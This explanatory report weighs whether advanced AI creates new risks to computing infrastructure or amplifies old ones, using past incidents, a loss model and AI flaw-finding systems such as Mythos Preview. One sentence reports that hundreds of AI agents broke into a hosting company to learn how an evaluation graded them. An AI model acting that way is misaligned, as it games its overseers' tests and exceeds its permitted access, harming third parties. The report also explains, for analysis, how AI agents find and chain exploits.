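# Does advanced AI create new risks to computing infrastructure, or amplify existing ones?

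## What computing infrastructure depends on, and how it failed before advanced AI

Computing infrastructure is the set of systems that other computer systems need in order to run. It includes operating systems such as Windows and Linux, programming languages, and libraries of ready-made code that programmers build on. It also includes cloud services, which rent out computing power and storage from large data centres, and chips, which, unlike software, can't be replaced by a download. Another part is encryption, which keeps messages private and lets a computer check that a website or an update comes from the party it names. Many of these are shared components, which very many systems depend on, so a single failure can affect all of those systems.

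Much of the software is open source, meaning anyone may read, copy and reuse the code, usually for free. Each project has one or more maintainers, often unpaid, who review proposed changes and release fixes.

### Flaws and fixes

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or hardware that lets someone make it do what it should not. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause harm. Many known flaws never have an exploit. A patch is a software update that repairs the flaw, but it protects only the machines it is installed on. Each system therefore has its own exposure window, the time during which attackers can get in through the flaw. The window ends when the system is patched, which may be years after the patch came out.

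A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before a fix exists. In early 2021 attackers used several zero-days in Microsoft Exchange, an email server that organisations run on their own premises. Microsoft estimated that about 400,000 customers were at risk, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The attackers left small programs on the servers they entered. Patching did not remove these programs, so the attackers could still use them to get back in.

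The public catalogue of known vulnerabilities gives each one a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier. Most arguments about whether software is getting less safe cite CVE counts, but these can rise because of a change in who assigns the identifiers, even if the software is no worse. For example, in early 2024 the team behind the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, gained the authority to assign its own CVEs. Black Duck's *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (2026) reports that kernel CVEs then rose from 290 in 2023 to over 3,500 in 2024.

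Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the maintainer privately and publishes only once a patch is ready, a practice called coordinated disclosure. It relies on the few people who know about the flaw keeping quiet until then, which they may not do if the component is very widely used.

### Why so much rests on so few people

Companies use open-source code widely because copying it is free and writing their own is expensive. A Harvard Business School paper estimates that firms would spend 3.5 times more on software if open source did not exist. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, reports this figure from an article written for the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. Black Duck, a software auditing company, found open source in 98% of the 947 commercial codebases it examined between November 2024 and October 2025. The average application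 contained 1,180 open-source components, up from 911 a year earlier. Many of these audits accompanied company takeovers, so the sample is not random, but with a share as high as 98%, a better sample would probably not change the result much.

Few people look after those components. In a count by the blog Open Source Security (2025), about 7 million of 11.8 million catalogued projects had a single maintainer, and the number was unknown for another 4 million. Single maintainers are also common among widely used packages. On npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, about half of the roughly 13,000 packages with more than a million downloads in one month had one maintainer. But of the ten packages with over a billion downloads, nine had several.

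Census III, a study by the Linux Foundation and Harvard researchers, drew on different data. *Insights into Open Source Software Usage and Security* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that the study used over 12 million observations of library use at 10,000 organisations. Its finding was slightly weaker, that much of the most widely used open-source software comes from "only a handful of contributors" (ADMIN Magazine, *Census III Report Details FOSS Health and Security Findings*). Even PHP, the language behind nearly 70% of websites and the subject of an emergency in October 2026, depends on a small number of volunteers, according to *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026).

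The cause is what economists would call a free-rider problem. Every firm gains from a well-kept library whether or not it pays, so most do not pay. The available money goes to a few organisations. The Linux Foundation took in about $292 million in 2024, Zorz reports, while the Apache Software Foundation, which relies on volunteers and sponsors, took in about $2.4 million.

Users also seldom know what their software contains. A program may depend on one library, which depends on a second, which depends on a third that the program's owner has never heard of. A software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of components, would help, but Zorz reports that the vast majority of open-source applications ship without one. The usual shortcut, an automated scan of the files where programmers declare the libraries they use, found 84% of the open-source components in Black Duck's audits. The rest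 had entered in other ways, such as through pasted snippets. Old flaws persist in these conditions. Four vulnerabilities in jQuery, a library for web pages, have had patches for years, yet each still appeared in at least a quarter of the audited codebases.

### Heartbleed and Log4Shell: flaws in shared code

OpenSSL is a library that encrypts connections between computers. At the end of 2011 the project accepted a small feature called the heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. The code did not check that the stated length matched the message's actual length. Anyone who sent a few bytes but stated a length of many thousands got back those few bytes plus whatever was next to them in the other computer's memory, up to 64 kilobytes at a time. That could include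 passwords or the private key a site used for encryption.

Neel Mehta of Google found the flaw, later named Heartbleed, on 21 March 2014, two years after OpenSSL released the code containing it. Codenomicon, a security firm, found it independently twelve days later, and the OpenSSL team published the patch on 7 April. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, estimated that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the world's million most popular had been vulnerable. The range is wide because many sites patched before anyone had scanned them. The researchers found no attacks before the announcement in traffic records from four networks. The first attempt came within a day of the announcement, and they eventually recorded attempts from almost 700 sources. The 500 most popular sites were no longer vulnerable within 48 hours. Almost two months later, 3% of encrypted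 sites in the top million still were.

Only some companies were warned privately before the flaw became public. Google patched its own servers on the day the flaw was discovered, and Cloudflare and Akamai, which carry traffic for many other sites, learned of it before the announcement. Cisco and Juniper, which make network equipment, and the makers of Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, found out when the public did.

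Heartbleed drew public attention to OpenSSL's finances. Steve Marquess, who raised money for the project through the OpenSSL Software Foundation, wrote in a post that donations usually came to about $2,000 a year and that one person worked on the library full time. The project was also short of qualified people. According to the same post, the foundation had about $100,000 in signed contracts, at $250 an hour, that nobody was free to work on, because the few people qualified to do it had day jobs and would not neglect the library itself. Marquess also pointed out that large companies and academic researchers had been reading the code for two years without seeing the mistake. More staff would have raised the odds of catching it, but nobody can say by how much.

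OpenSSL was able to fix its staffing shortage. An industry fund paid for two full-time developers for three years. By August 2023, OpenSSL could pay eight full-time consultants, mainly from support contracts with companies (OpenSSL, 2023).

The Log4Shell flaw of December 2021 was harder to fix because many of the people responsible for fixing it did not know their systems had it. Log4j is a free component that records what a program does, and developers had built it into thousands of other packages. In 2013 its volunteer maintainers accepted a feature that let a log entry contain an instruction to look something up elsewhere. An attacker only had to get certain text into the log, for instance by typing it into a field that the program logged. The program would then fetch code from the attacker's server and run it. US government analysts rated the flaw's severity 10 out of 10.

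The handling of the Log4j flaw shows the limits of coordinated disclosure. An engineer at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, reported the flaw privately on 24 November 2021. The Apache Software Foundation, which houses Log4j, judged secrecy impractical for such widely used software, and its volunteers worked on the fix in public. On 9 December, one day before the official patch, a Chinese security firm posted a partly obscured exploit on the messaging service WeChat. In its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board said it was reasonable to suppose that someone had worked out the flaw from the unreleased fix, but it could not confirm this.

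No one had a full list of Log4j's users, so organisations had to search their own systems for it. One US federal department spent 33,000 hours on the response. Within five days Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second to exploit it. But the board found that, "somewhat surprisingly", exploitation had stayed below what many experts predicted, and it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j. That finding is uncertain because many organisations do not record such attacks and no one collects the figures centrally. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

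### SolarWinds and xz: trust in the supplier

Even without a mistake in the code, attackers can corrupt the software supply chain, which consists of the packages, tools, accounts and build systems through which code reaches its users.

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold Orion, a program that organisations used to monitor their networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service entered the company's systems as early as January 2019 and first tried out harmless test code. From February 2020 it placed a backdoor, a hidden means of remote access, in a file included in Orion's regular updates, which SolarWinds then sent to its customers. On each machine, the backdoor stayed inactive for about two weeks, then collected information and sent it to the attackers, who chose which victims to pursue further. A security firm found evidence of the campaign in November 2020 and announced it the next month.

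SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a tainted update and that the attackers went on to compromise fewer than 100 of them. Nine US federal agencies were among the victims. The attackers compromised so few because they wanted intelligence and chose their targets. GAO notes that the same access would have allowed far more destructive operations. The attack reached customers through software updates, which organizations are normally advised to install promptly to fix known flaws.

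For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found in most versions of Linux. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began to send in useful changes. The following year other accounts, which nobody has tied to real people, complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to bring in help. Collin replied that the project was an unpaid hobby and mentioned long-term mental health problems. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and, in February and March 2024, released two versions containing a backdoor. On certain Linux systems, the backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through the program that administrators use to log in remotely.

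Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should, traced the delay to xz and published the discovery on 29 March 2024. The damage was slight because the tainted versions had reached mainly test and development editions of Linux, and not yet the stable editions that most servers run. But the attack had taken somebody more than two years of patient, competent work, and it was caught only because one person was curious about a small delay.

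### CrowdStrike and Amazon: failure without an attacker

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed its customers' Windows computers. Its program Falcon runs partly inside the Windows kernel, which lets it monitor the whole system but also means an error can crash the machine. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon new rules for detecting attacks. One kind of rule had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare them with. Earlier rules accepted anything in the last field, so the mismatch had done no harm, and the tests missed it because they also accepted anything there. The 19 July update included a rule that checked the 21st field, so Falcon tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

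CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, based on the times in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. The update took down about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to a Microsoft count reported in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. These were under 1% of all Windows devices, but they included machines at hospitals and airlines. The remedies in CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) include staged rollout, an old precaution in which an update goes to a small group of machines before the rest.

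Cloud services concentrate dependence in another way, since customers who share no software may still share a data centre. One such shared dependency failed on 19 and 20 October 2025 in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon's cloud business, AWS. One of its databases, DynamoDB, relies on automatic programs to keep its entry in the internet's address directory up to date. One of these programs ran unusually slowly and wrote an outdated list of addresses over a newer one. A second program then deleted the outdated list during routine cleanup, which left the entry empty, and the automation could not repair it.

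Engineers restored the entry by hand in under three hours, but the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half. The system that manages Amazon's rented servers depended on DynamoDB. When the database came back, that system had so many physical machines to re-register that its attempts expired before they could finish, and AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* acknowledges that there was no established recovery procedure. Servers already running stayed healthy, but customers had trouble starting new ones until the afternoon. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the affected services. Some customers of an Amazon data-analysis service could not run queries in any region of the world for about an hour and a half, because the service had a hidden dependence on systems in Virginia.

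Advanced AI caused none of these six events. CrowdStrike's product contains AI models, but the company said in its analysis that the faulty rules were separate from them. A missing length check, an unpaid maintainer and a badly timed clean-up were enough to put a large share of the world's computers at risk or out of action.

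## What would count as a new risk, and who holds which view

People who call an AI risk new may mean that attacks have become more common, that each attack does more damage, or that harm now happens in a way it never did before. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others, so it helps to split the loss from attacks into parts that are measurable in principle.

### Five factors that multiply

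The loss to expect from attacks over a given period is roughly a product:

expected loss = usable flaws × systems sharing each flaw × days exposed × successful attacks per system per day × loss per attack

A flaw is usable here if some attacker has a working exploit for it. Other flaws add nothing to the loss, however serious they are. Heartbleed, for instance, may have caused no loss before it was announced. The second factor accounts for shared components, and it was enormous for Log4j. The third factor is how long systems stay exposed.

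The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Starting point | AI doubles usable flaws and attack rate | The same, with faster patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable flaws | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Systems sharing each flaw | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days exposed | 30 | 30 | 5 |
| Successful attacks per system per day | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Loss per attack | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss | $1.5 million | $6 million | $1 million |

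Two doublings quadruple the loss, but cutting exposure from 30 days to 5 divides it by six, which more than cancels the increase. Cutting exposure to seven and a half days would exactly cancel it. So even if AI is proven to find more flaws, we can infer little about losses without also knowing how fast owners patch.

The product is a simplification, because its factors affect one another. A fix can show attackers where the flaw was, as may have happened with Log4Shell, so publishing it sooner can raise the attack rate on machines that haven't installed it yet. An average also doesn't show how closely attacks are bunched in time. A thousand attacks in one afternoon probably do more damage apiece than a thousand spread over a year, since the same few specialists must handle them all.

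AI amplifies a risk when it raises one or more of the factors. It creates a new kind of risk when it adds a path to harm that the product of those factors leaves out, and that did not exist or was not practical without AI. The CrowdStrike crash is outside the product, which is zero because there was no attacker, but it is not a new kind of risk because faulty updates were crashing computers long before advanced AI. An AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computer while pursuing an ordinary task, with nobody intending an attack, is a candidate.

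A threshold effect lies between the two. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a team can repair 50 flaws a week. It can keep up with 40 reports a week, or 48. At 60, its backlog grows by 10 a week, and after a year a new report waits more than ten weeks to be repaired. Reports have risen by only half from 40, and nobody has used a new technique, but flaws now stay open for months instead of days, and the delay is still growing.

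An exploit that AI can build but no human could is hard to classify. Before AI, the number of usable flaws of that kind was zero, and multiplying zero by anything still gives zero. It therefore seems wrong to say that AI amplified the risk, even though the number of usable flaws is an ordinary factor in it. But it is hard to show that no human could have built the exploit, rather than that nobody had tried hard enough.

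### Four tests

AI's marginal risk is the harm that would not have happened without it. If an attacker uses an AI tool to guess the password of an account with no second login step, the marginal risk may be small, because an ordinary guessing program would have got in too. Whether a harm would have happened anyway can depend on how far ahead one looks. An attack that human experts would have managed three years later is an old risk brought forward, although its victims had three years less to prepare.

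One sign of a new risk would be a break in a measured trend. Much of the argument about this concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the US company Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a British government assessment, the AI Security Institute described the model as a step up from its predecessors at a time when cyber performance was already improving fast. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, maintains in *The AI Security Landscape* that today's models follow a longstanding trend and were not an unexpected jump.

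Both can be right, since steady doubling also produces larger and larger steps. AI's ability to find flaws can stay on trend and still produce more discoveries than a repair team can handle. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the policy think tank IAPS, gives counts that roughly fit steady doubling. An AI model found its first previously unknown flaw in 2024, reported discoveries stayed in the single or double digits for most of 2025, and one model released in February 2026 found over 500.

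The answer also depends on which trend one measures. Martin (2026) reported on 22 September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that no comparable rise in attacks had yet appeared.

A risk could count as new if AI removes a limit on attackers, and skilled labour has been an important one. IAPS notes that a sophisticated exploit can take people days or weeks to build, and winning the trust of the xz maintainer took far longer. If AI agents could do that work on a hundred projects at once, the method would be old, but its use would no longer be limited by the number of patient and competent people who wanted to do it.

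One test of whether a risk is new is whether defences that used to work stop working. According to Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), by October 2025 defenders had already lost the time to patch a flaw after it becomes known and the protection of keeping its details secret. But they never had much time to patch, as the rush to exploit Heartbleed showed. To show that a defence has failed because of AI, we need to know how well it worked before.

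The tests can give different results for the same case. A tool that tries passwords at hundreds of organisations at once uses nothing new, and a human attacker might have breached any one of its victims. But the tool may remove a limit if no group had enough people to attack all those organisations.

### Continuity

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI normal to reject the picture of it as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They still allow for large effects, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. Readers misunderstood the word often enough that Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) began *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* by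 explaining that normal does not mean mundane or predictable.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) revised part of their view on 14 September 2026, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They conceded that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at tasks such as hacking, and that they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions. They also conceded that they had given too little weight to jaggedness, the tendency of AI to be much better at some tasks than at others. They now think it plausible that AI agents will upset the balance between attack and defence, and they single out cyber attack as an urgent risk because agents can carry it out autonomously.

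Kapoor and Narayanan kept their continuity hypothesis. In 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan take such incidents as support for the hypothesis, because the behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. Used this way, the hypothesis is about how much warning society gets. Despite its name, it could be true even if AI has created new kinds of risk to computing infrastructure.

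Security practitioners had a more practical reason for doubt after Mythos Preview appeared. David Lindner, head of information security at the software firm Contrast Security, told Fortune (2026) in April that finding flaws had never been the difficulty. "We actually have a pile of them that we just don't fix," he said. A month later, Reuters' *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) collected similar opinions. Isaac Evans, who runs the security firm Semgrep, called the model a real technical advance but thought the response went beyond what anyone knew about its effects in practice. An experienced bug hunter with early access said that AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle for months, if not years, and that the hard part was checking them, ranking them and fixing them without breaking anything. Cynthia Kaiser, a former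 FBI official, pointed out that most threats still involved no AI at all.

In terms of the product, these people think exposure matters more than the number of flaws. Their argument is persuasive about finding flaws but less so about exploiting them. Unrepaired flaws do limited harm while few of them have exploits, but if AI makes exploits easy to write, attackers could use many more of those flaws. The flaw-hunter also acknowledged that Mythos Preview needed less detailed instructions than earlier models, so its users need less skill.

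Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security officer, is harder to assign to either view. He told Reuters that getting the most from the model required ample computing power and a rigorous harness, the software setting in which a model runs with its instructions and limits. But Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* quotes him as saying that AI capabilities "have crossed a threshold". Cisco was a launch partner in Anthropic's programme for the model, which is some reason to discount his statement. He was also referring to a threshold in the urgency of protecting infrastructure, and someone who thinks AI only amplifies old risks could agree with that.

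In 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security credited Mythos Preview with unprecedented capabilities in *Frontier artificial intelligence*, guidance published soon after the model's announcement. It advised organisations to assume that AI-driven exploitation could outpace suppliers' patches. In June the Centre signed a statement by the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. The statement said that frontier models would fundamentally transform both attack and defence within months, according to BetaKit's *Five Eyes alliance warns of potential AI-powered cyber threat “crises”*.

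The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security was more specific in October, after a Chinese group had used an AI framework called ARTEX against hundreds of organisations. ARTEX helped to identify targets, test passwords and explore the networks it entered. "None of these techniques are new," the Centre wrote in its *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026), but it described the ability to link them, automate them and repeat them across many targets as new. So the Centre sees labour as less of a limit on attackers than before, though it added that the fundamentals of good security remained effective.

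The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security repeated in *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026), dated 21 November, that attacks were not yet fully autonomous, since people still chose the targets and oversaw the operation. Its British counterpart, the NCSC, expressed much the same position in the title of its post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin reported that David Chismon, who co-wrote that post, had warned in September that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders could. His warning is compatible with the post, since the weaknesses can be old even if the balance is getting worse for defenders.

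In Canada, TECHNATION's *Cyber Intelligence Quarterly Brief* (June 2026) also reported that its industry contributors agreed AI was dramatically accelerating existing threats but not introducing entirely new categories of threat.

A few sceptics go further and distrust the warnings themselves. Lawson (2026) wrote *The Day After 2* in October in response to reports that AI companies expected a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack, within 6 to 12 months. He sees the reports as part of a thirty-year pattern in US cyber policy, in which the worry of serious people is treated as evidence. A record of failed forecasts is a good reason to discount the next one, but it has no bearing on claims that others can check, such as whether an exploit works.

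### Discontinuity

Anthropic published its account of Mythos Preview's cyber abilities on 7 April 2026. Old Dominion University (2026) summarised that the model went beyond finding flaws in source code and also built and ran exploits. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point* quotes a technologist, Sarosh Nagar, who thought the notable part was the model's ability to chain exploits more autonomously than its predecessors. Chaining means using several flaws in sequence when no single one would get the attacker far enough.

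These abilities came from general improvements, not special training in hacking, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. That makes the claim more worrying, because every leading AI company is pursuing the same improvements and could develop the same abilities without trying to.

Anthropic expected a tumultuous transition and then a lasting advantage for defenders, according to the website mythos.one. It cited the precedent of fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual input to make it fail, which eventually helped defenders more than attackers. Anthropic benefits if people believe its warnings, and Reuters observed that the alarm had raised the company's stature. But the AI Security Institute also found significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks in its own tests.

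*PHP2Shell*, published by the security company Wiz on 21 October (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026), makes a bolder claim. It describes flaws that had been in the core of PHP for decades and credits AI with uncovering them. Showing that an attacker could exploit them took a chain of steps "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve". That description still places the work within human ability, so a determined team might have done it without AI. But if none did in all those years, this comes close to the awkward case of a factor that rises from zero.

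*SoK*, an August survey from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, makes a broader argument. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) screened 250 publications on AI and critical infrastructure such as power, water and hospitals. They kept 226 and coded each against fifty questions, which they merged into 21 categories under five areas of risk. In each area, they separated risks that AI inherits from older technology, risks it intensifies and risks that are new in kind. The table summarizes their scheme and gives the number of sources for each area, with some sources counted in more than one.

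| Area of risk (sources) | Inherited | Intensified by AI | New with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers' abilities (157) | Automation of attackers' tasks | Scale and speed | Coordinated agents that carry an attack through several stages |
| Ways in before an AI system goes live (65) | Poisoned training data, backdoors | Many users dependent on one model | Tampered document sources for AI assistants; staff use of unapproved AI tools |
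| Spread between systems (23) | Failures that pass between dependent systems | Shared models that fail everywhere at once | Spread at machine speed; protective AI that worsens a disturbance |
| Human control (40) | Excessive trust in automation | Opaque and persuasive outputs | Actions too fast for people to stop |
| Capacity to respond (35) | Shortages of skilled staff | More suppliers and dependencies to check | Incidents involving models, prompts and tool permissions |

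Thapa and colleagues conclude that AI "can expand what is operationally feasible" for attackers, as well as make existing techniques faster. They see the distinctive change as coordination across the stages of an attack, which used to need closer human direction. They caution that although AI lowers the skill an attacker needs, attackers still need access to the target and operational judgement. Methods that work on office computers also do not work on industrial equipment without knowledge of the particular site. The evidence was strongest for attacks that people still partly directed.

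The survey's search for publications ended in January 2026, three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it probably understates what attackers can now do. It may overstate the risk of failures spreading between systems, which would matter most for shared components. Its claims about spread rest on only 23 sources, and Thapa and colleagues call the empirical evidence sparse. A power operator's AI forecast could plausibly set off failures in neighbouring systems, but there is little evidence of this so far.

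The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report by a mostly Chinese group with a co-lead from Cambridge, similarly argues that risks arise and spread differently as models become more capable and are built into more of the systems people work with. It counts risks to critical systems among those that have already caused considerable real-world harm.

### The National Academies' mixed view

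The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*, a rapid expert consultation, on 24 June 2026, before ARTEX and the PHP flaws became public. It contains no formal findings, but its diagnosis combines parts of each camp's view. It begins with a parallel to the late 1990s, when organisations connected their computers to the internet faster than they learned to secure them. Security got less attention because it was hard to measure, while capability was easy to demonstrate. Major incidents eventually led to better software practices, a security profession, reporting rules and cyber insurance.

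The experts expect attackers to gain first because AI can easily cut the steps and time needed to find flaws, build exploits and write deceptive messages. It does much less to shorten defenders' work, which includes checking alerts, coordinating several teams and installing patches without interrupting the organisation. Of the factors multiplied together, the number of usable flaws and the attack rate rise quickly, while the days of exposure fall slowly. Over a longer period, the experts think the advantage could shift to defenders. Paul England, one of the authors, called the short-term outlook concerning and the longer-term one "cautiously optimistic" (Galvin, 2026, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*).

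They also warn that there is no widely accepted way to measure AI's cyber abilities or track them over time. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the trend test, including both sides of the argument over Mythos Preview.

The National Academies call the present a turning point, and their experts write that AI is "introducing new forms of risk". They list four features that set AI apart from the early internet. Two of these, the speed at which AI improves and spreads and its growing place in essential services, mainly raise factors already in the product. The other two are that generative AI comes with no clear guarantees about its behaviour and that agents can now act on their own over many steps. Together, these two allow an agent's mistake to spread through a series of automated systems with no attacker involved, a risk for which the product has no term.

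## Finding flaws

Someone has to find a flaw before anyone can exploit or repair it. Finding flaws in well-maintained software used to be slow work for a few specialists, and the first big claims about AI and security were about this step.

### Review, static analysis and fuzzing

The oldest way to find flaws is to read the code. A skilled reviewer can recognise almost any kind of mistake, but the Linux kernel alone has more than 40 million lines, and reviewers tend to skip parts they assume somebody else has checked.

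In static analysis, a program searches source code for patterns known to be dangerous, without running the code. This is quick and covers all of the code, but it often misses complicated logic errors and flaws that depend on the exact timing of events.

A fuzzer runs software on millions of random or slightly altered inputs and records the ones that crash it. Better fuzzers, such as AFL, keep any input that runs lines of code that earlier inputs didn't reach, and alter it further to reach code deeper in the program.

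Fuzzers still miss some flaws. A line of code may be safe for nearly every value and unsafe for one, and once a fuzzer has run the line, nothing steers it toward that value. Fuzzers also rely on crashes to detect flaws, so they miss those that don't cause a crash, such as a login page that lets people in without a password.

### How an AI agent searches

An early success came in October 2024, when Big Sleep, an AI agent that Google built to look for flaws, found one in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The researchers showed the agent a recent change to the code and asked it to look for related mistakes that might remain. Google Project Zero (2024), the company's team of flaw hunters, published the agent's steps.

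The agent read the change and guessed that SQLite might mishandle certain search conditions. Its first test failed because that copy of SQLite lacked a required add-on. The agent then searched the source code for a built-in feature that would reach the same code, and wrote a one-line query that crashed SQLite. It correctly explained that one function treated −1, a special marker, as an ordinary column number, and so wrote to memory just before the start of a list. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the same day, before it appeared in an official release.

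The researchers then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing, but did not find it in 150 hours of processor time. However, existing fuzzing set-ups for SQLite had left out the relevant feature or tested an older version, and the team thought a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably do at least as well as their agent.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview followed much the same steps in 2026 with far less guidance. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. The model first rates each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain a flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that handles raw data from the internet gets a 5. The researchers then start many copies of the agent, each with a different file to focus on and a prompt that amounts to "please find a vulnerability". Each copy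 reads the code, forms a hypothesis, runs the program to test it, and repeats this until it gives up or writes a report with a demonstration. Another copy of the model then checks whether the reported flaw is real and important.

Memory errors are easy to check with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects when a program accesses memory it should not. No equivalent tool exists for logic errors, but an AI agent can still look for them by working out what a function is meant to do and comparing that with what it does. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found ways around the login step in web applications, and mistakes in cryptography libraries that would let an attacker forge certificates. Their claims about logic errors deserve more caution because they acknowledge that they cannot verify these nearly as reliably as memory errors.

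A flaw in FFmpeg, a library that much of the world's video software relies on, shows how a memory error can survive years of fuzzing. FFmpeg divides each picture into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each block of the picture, using 65,535 to mean that no slice owns the block. Real videos use a handful of slices per picture. But an attacker can make a picture with 65,536 of them, so that one slice is numbered 65,535, and FFmpeg then writes outside its memory. Fuzzers must have run this code many times without trying that number. The flaw was 16 years old when Mythos Preview found it, though Carlini and colleagues doubt that it would be easy to exploit.

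The model's best-known discovery was a more serious, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which stretches have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. A report can remove a gap from the list or add one at the end. If a single report removed the only gap and also added one, OpenBSD would try to attach the new gap to the deleted entry, and the machine would crash. This combination looked impossible, because the reported stretch would have to start both before the gap and after the last byte received.

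However, the positions are 32-bit numbers, which return to zero after about four billion. OpenBSD compared two positions by subtracting them and looking at the sign, which works only if they are less than half the range apart. On a counter that runs from 0 to 7, the same method puts 5 before 1 but after 2, even though 1 comes before 2. OpenBSD never checked where the reported stretch started, so an attacker could choose a starting position about half the range away and crash the machine remotely. Apparently no human reviewer had worked this out in 27 years, although one could have followed every step.

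### The record from 2024 to 2026

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the first large test of such systems, the AI Cyber Challenge. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source software, and the teams' systems had to find and repair them without human help. At the semifinal in August 2024, the systems found 37% of the planted flaws. A year later they found 54 of 63, or 86%, at about $152 per task, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The systems also found 18 real flaws, which matter more because planted flaws may be easier to find. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists had found another 83 by March 2026.

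By 2025, general-purpose models could also find flaws, but within limits. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan described how OpenAI's o3 model found a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel. He thought o3 had a reasonable chance with problems that fit into fewer than 10,000 lines of code.

OpenSSL was a harder target because researchers had examined it closely ever since Heartbleed. In January 2026 the project fixed twelve flaws at once, and the security firm AISLE announced that its AI system had found all of them, including some dating back to 1998. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits AISLE's researchers with all twelve, one of them jointly with someone outside the firm. It rates one flaw high in severity, one moderate and ten low. The record names people, not software, so AISLE's own account is the only evidence of how much the system did by itself.

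AISLE's success with OpenSSL extends beyond one batch of flaws. By its own count, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, it found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws with CVE numbers from 2025. In April it found five of the next seven, according to Fort in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*. These shares are high partly because AISLE was looking harder than everybody else.

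Claude Opus 4.6, the Anthropic model that found over 500 flaws in open-source software by February 2026, also spent two weeks on the Firefox browser and reported its first flaw after twenty minutes. Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent 112 reports to Mozilla, which makes Firefox. The reports led to 22 CVEs, more than Mozilla had received from all sources in any month of 2025, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high in severity. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs in all. So nearly every report described a real bug, but only about one in five of those bugs was a security flaw.

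Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview in April were larger and harder to check. Carlini and colleagues reported thousands of flaws of high or critical severity, but developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found. Outside experts Anthropic hired reviewed 198 reports and agreed with the model's severity rating on 89% of them. The company sends its most severe findings to reviewers first, so these 198 may not be typical of the rest.

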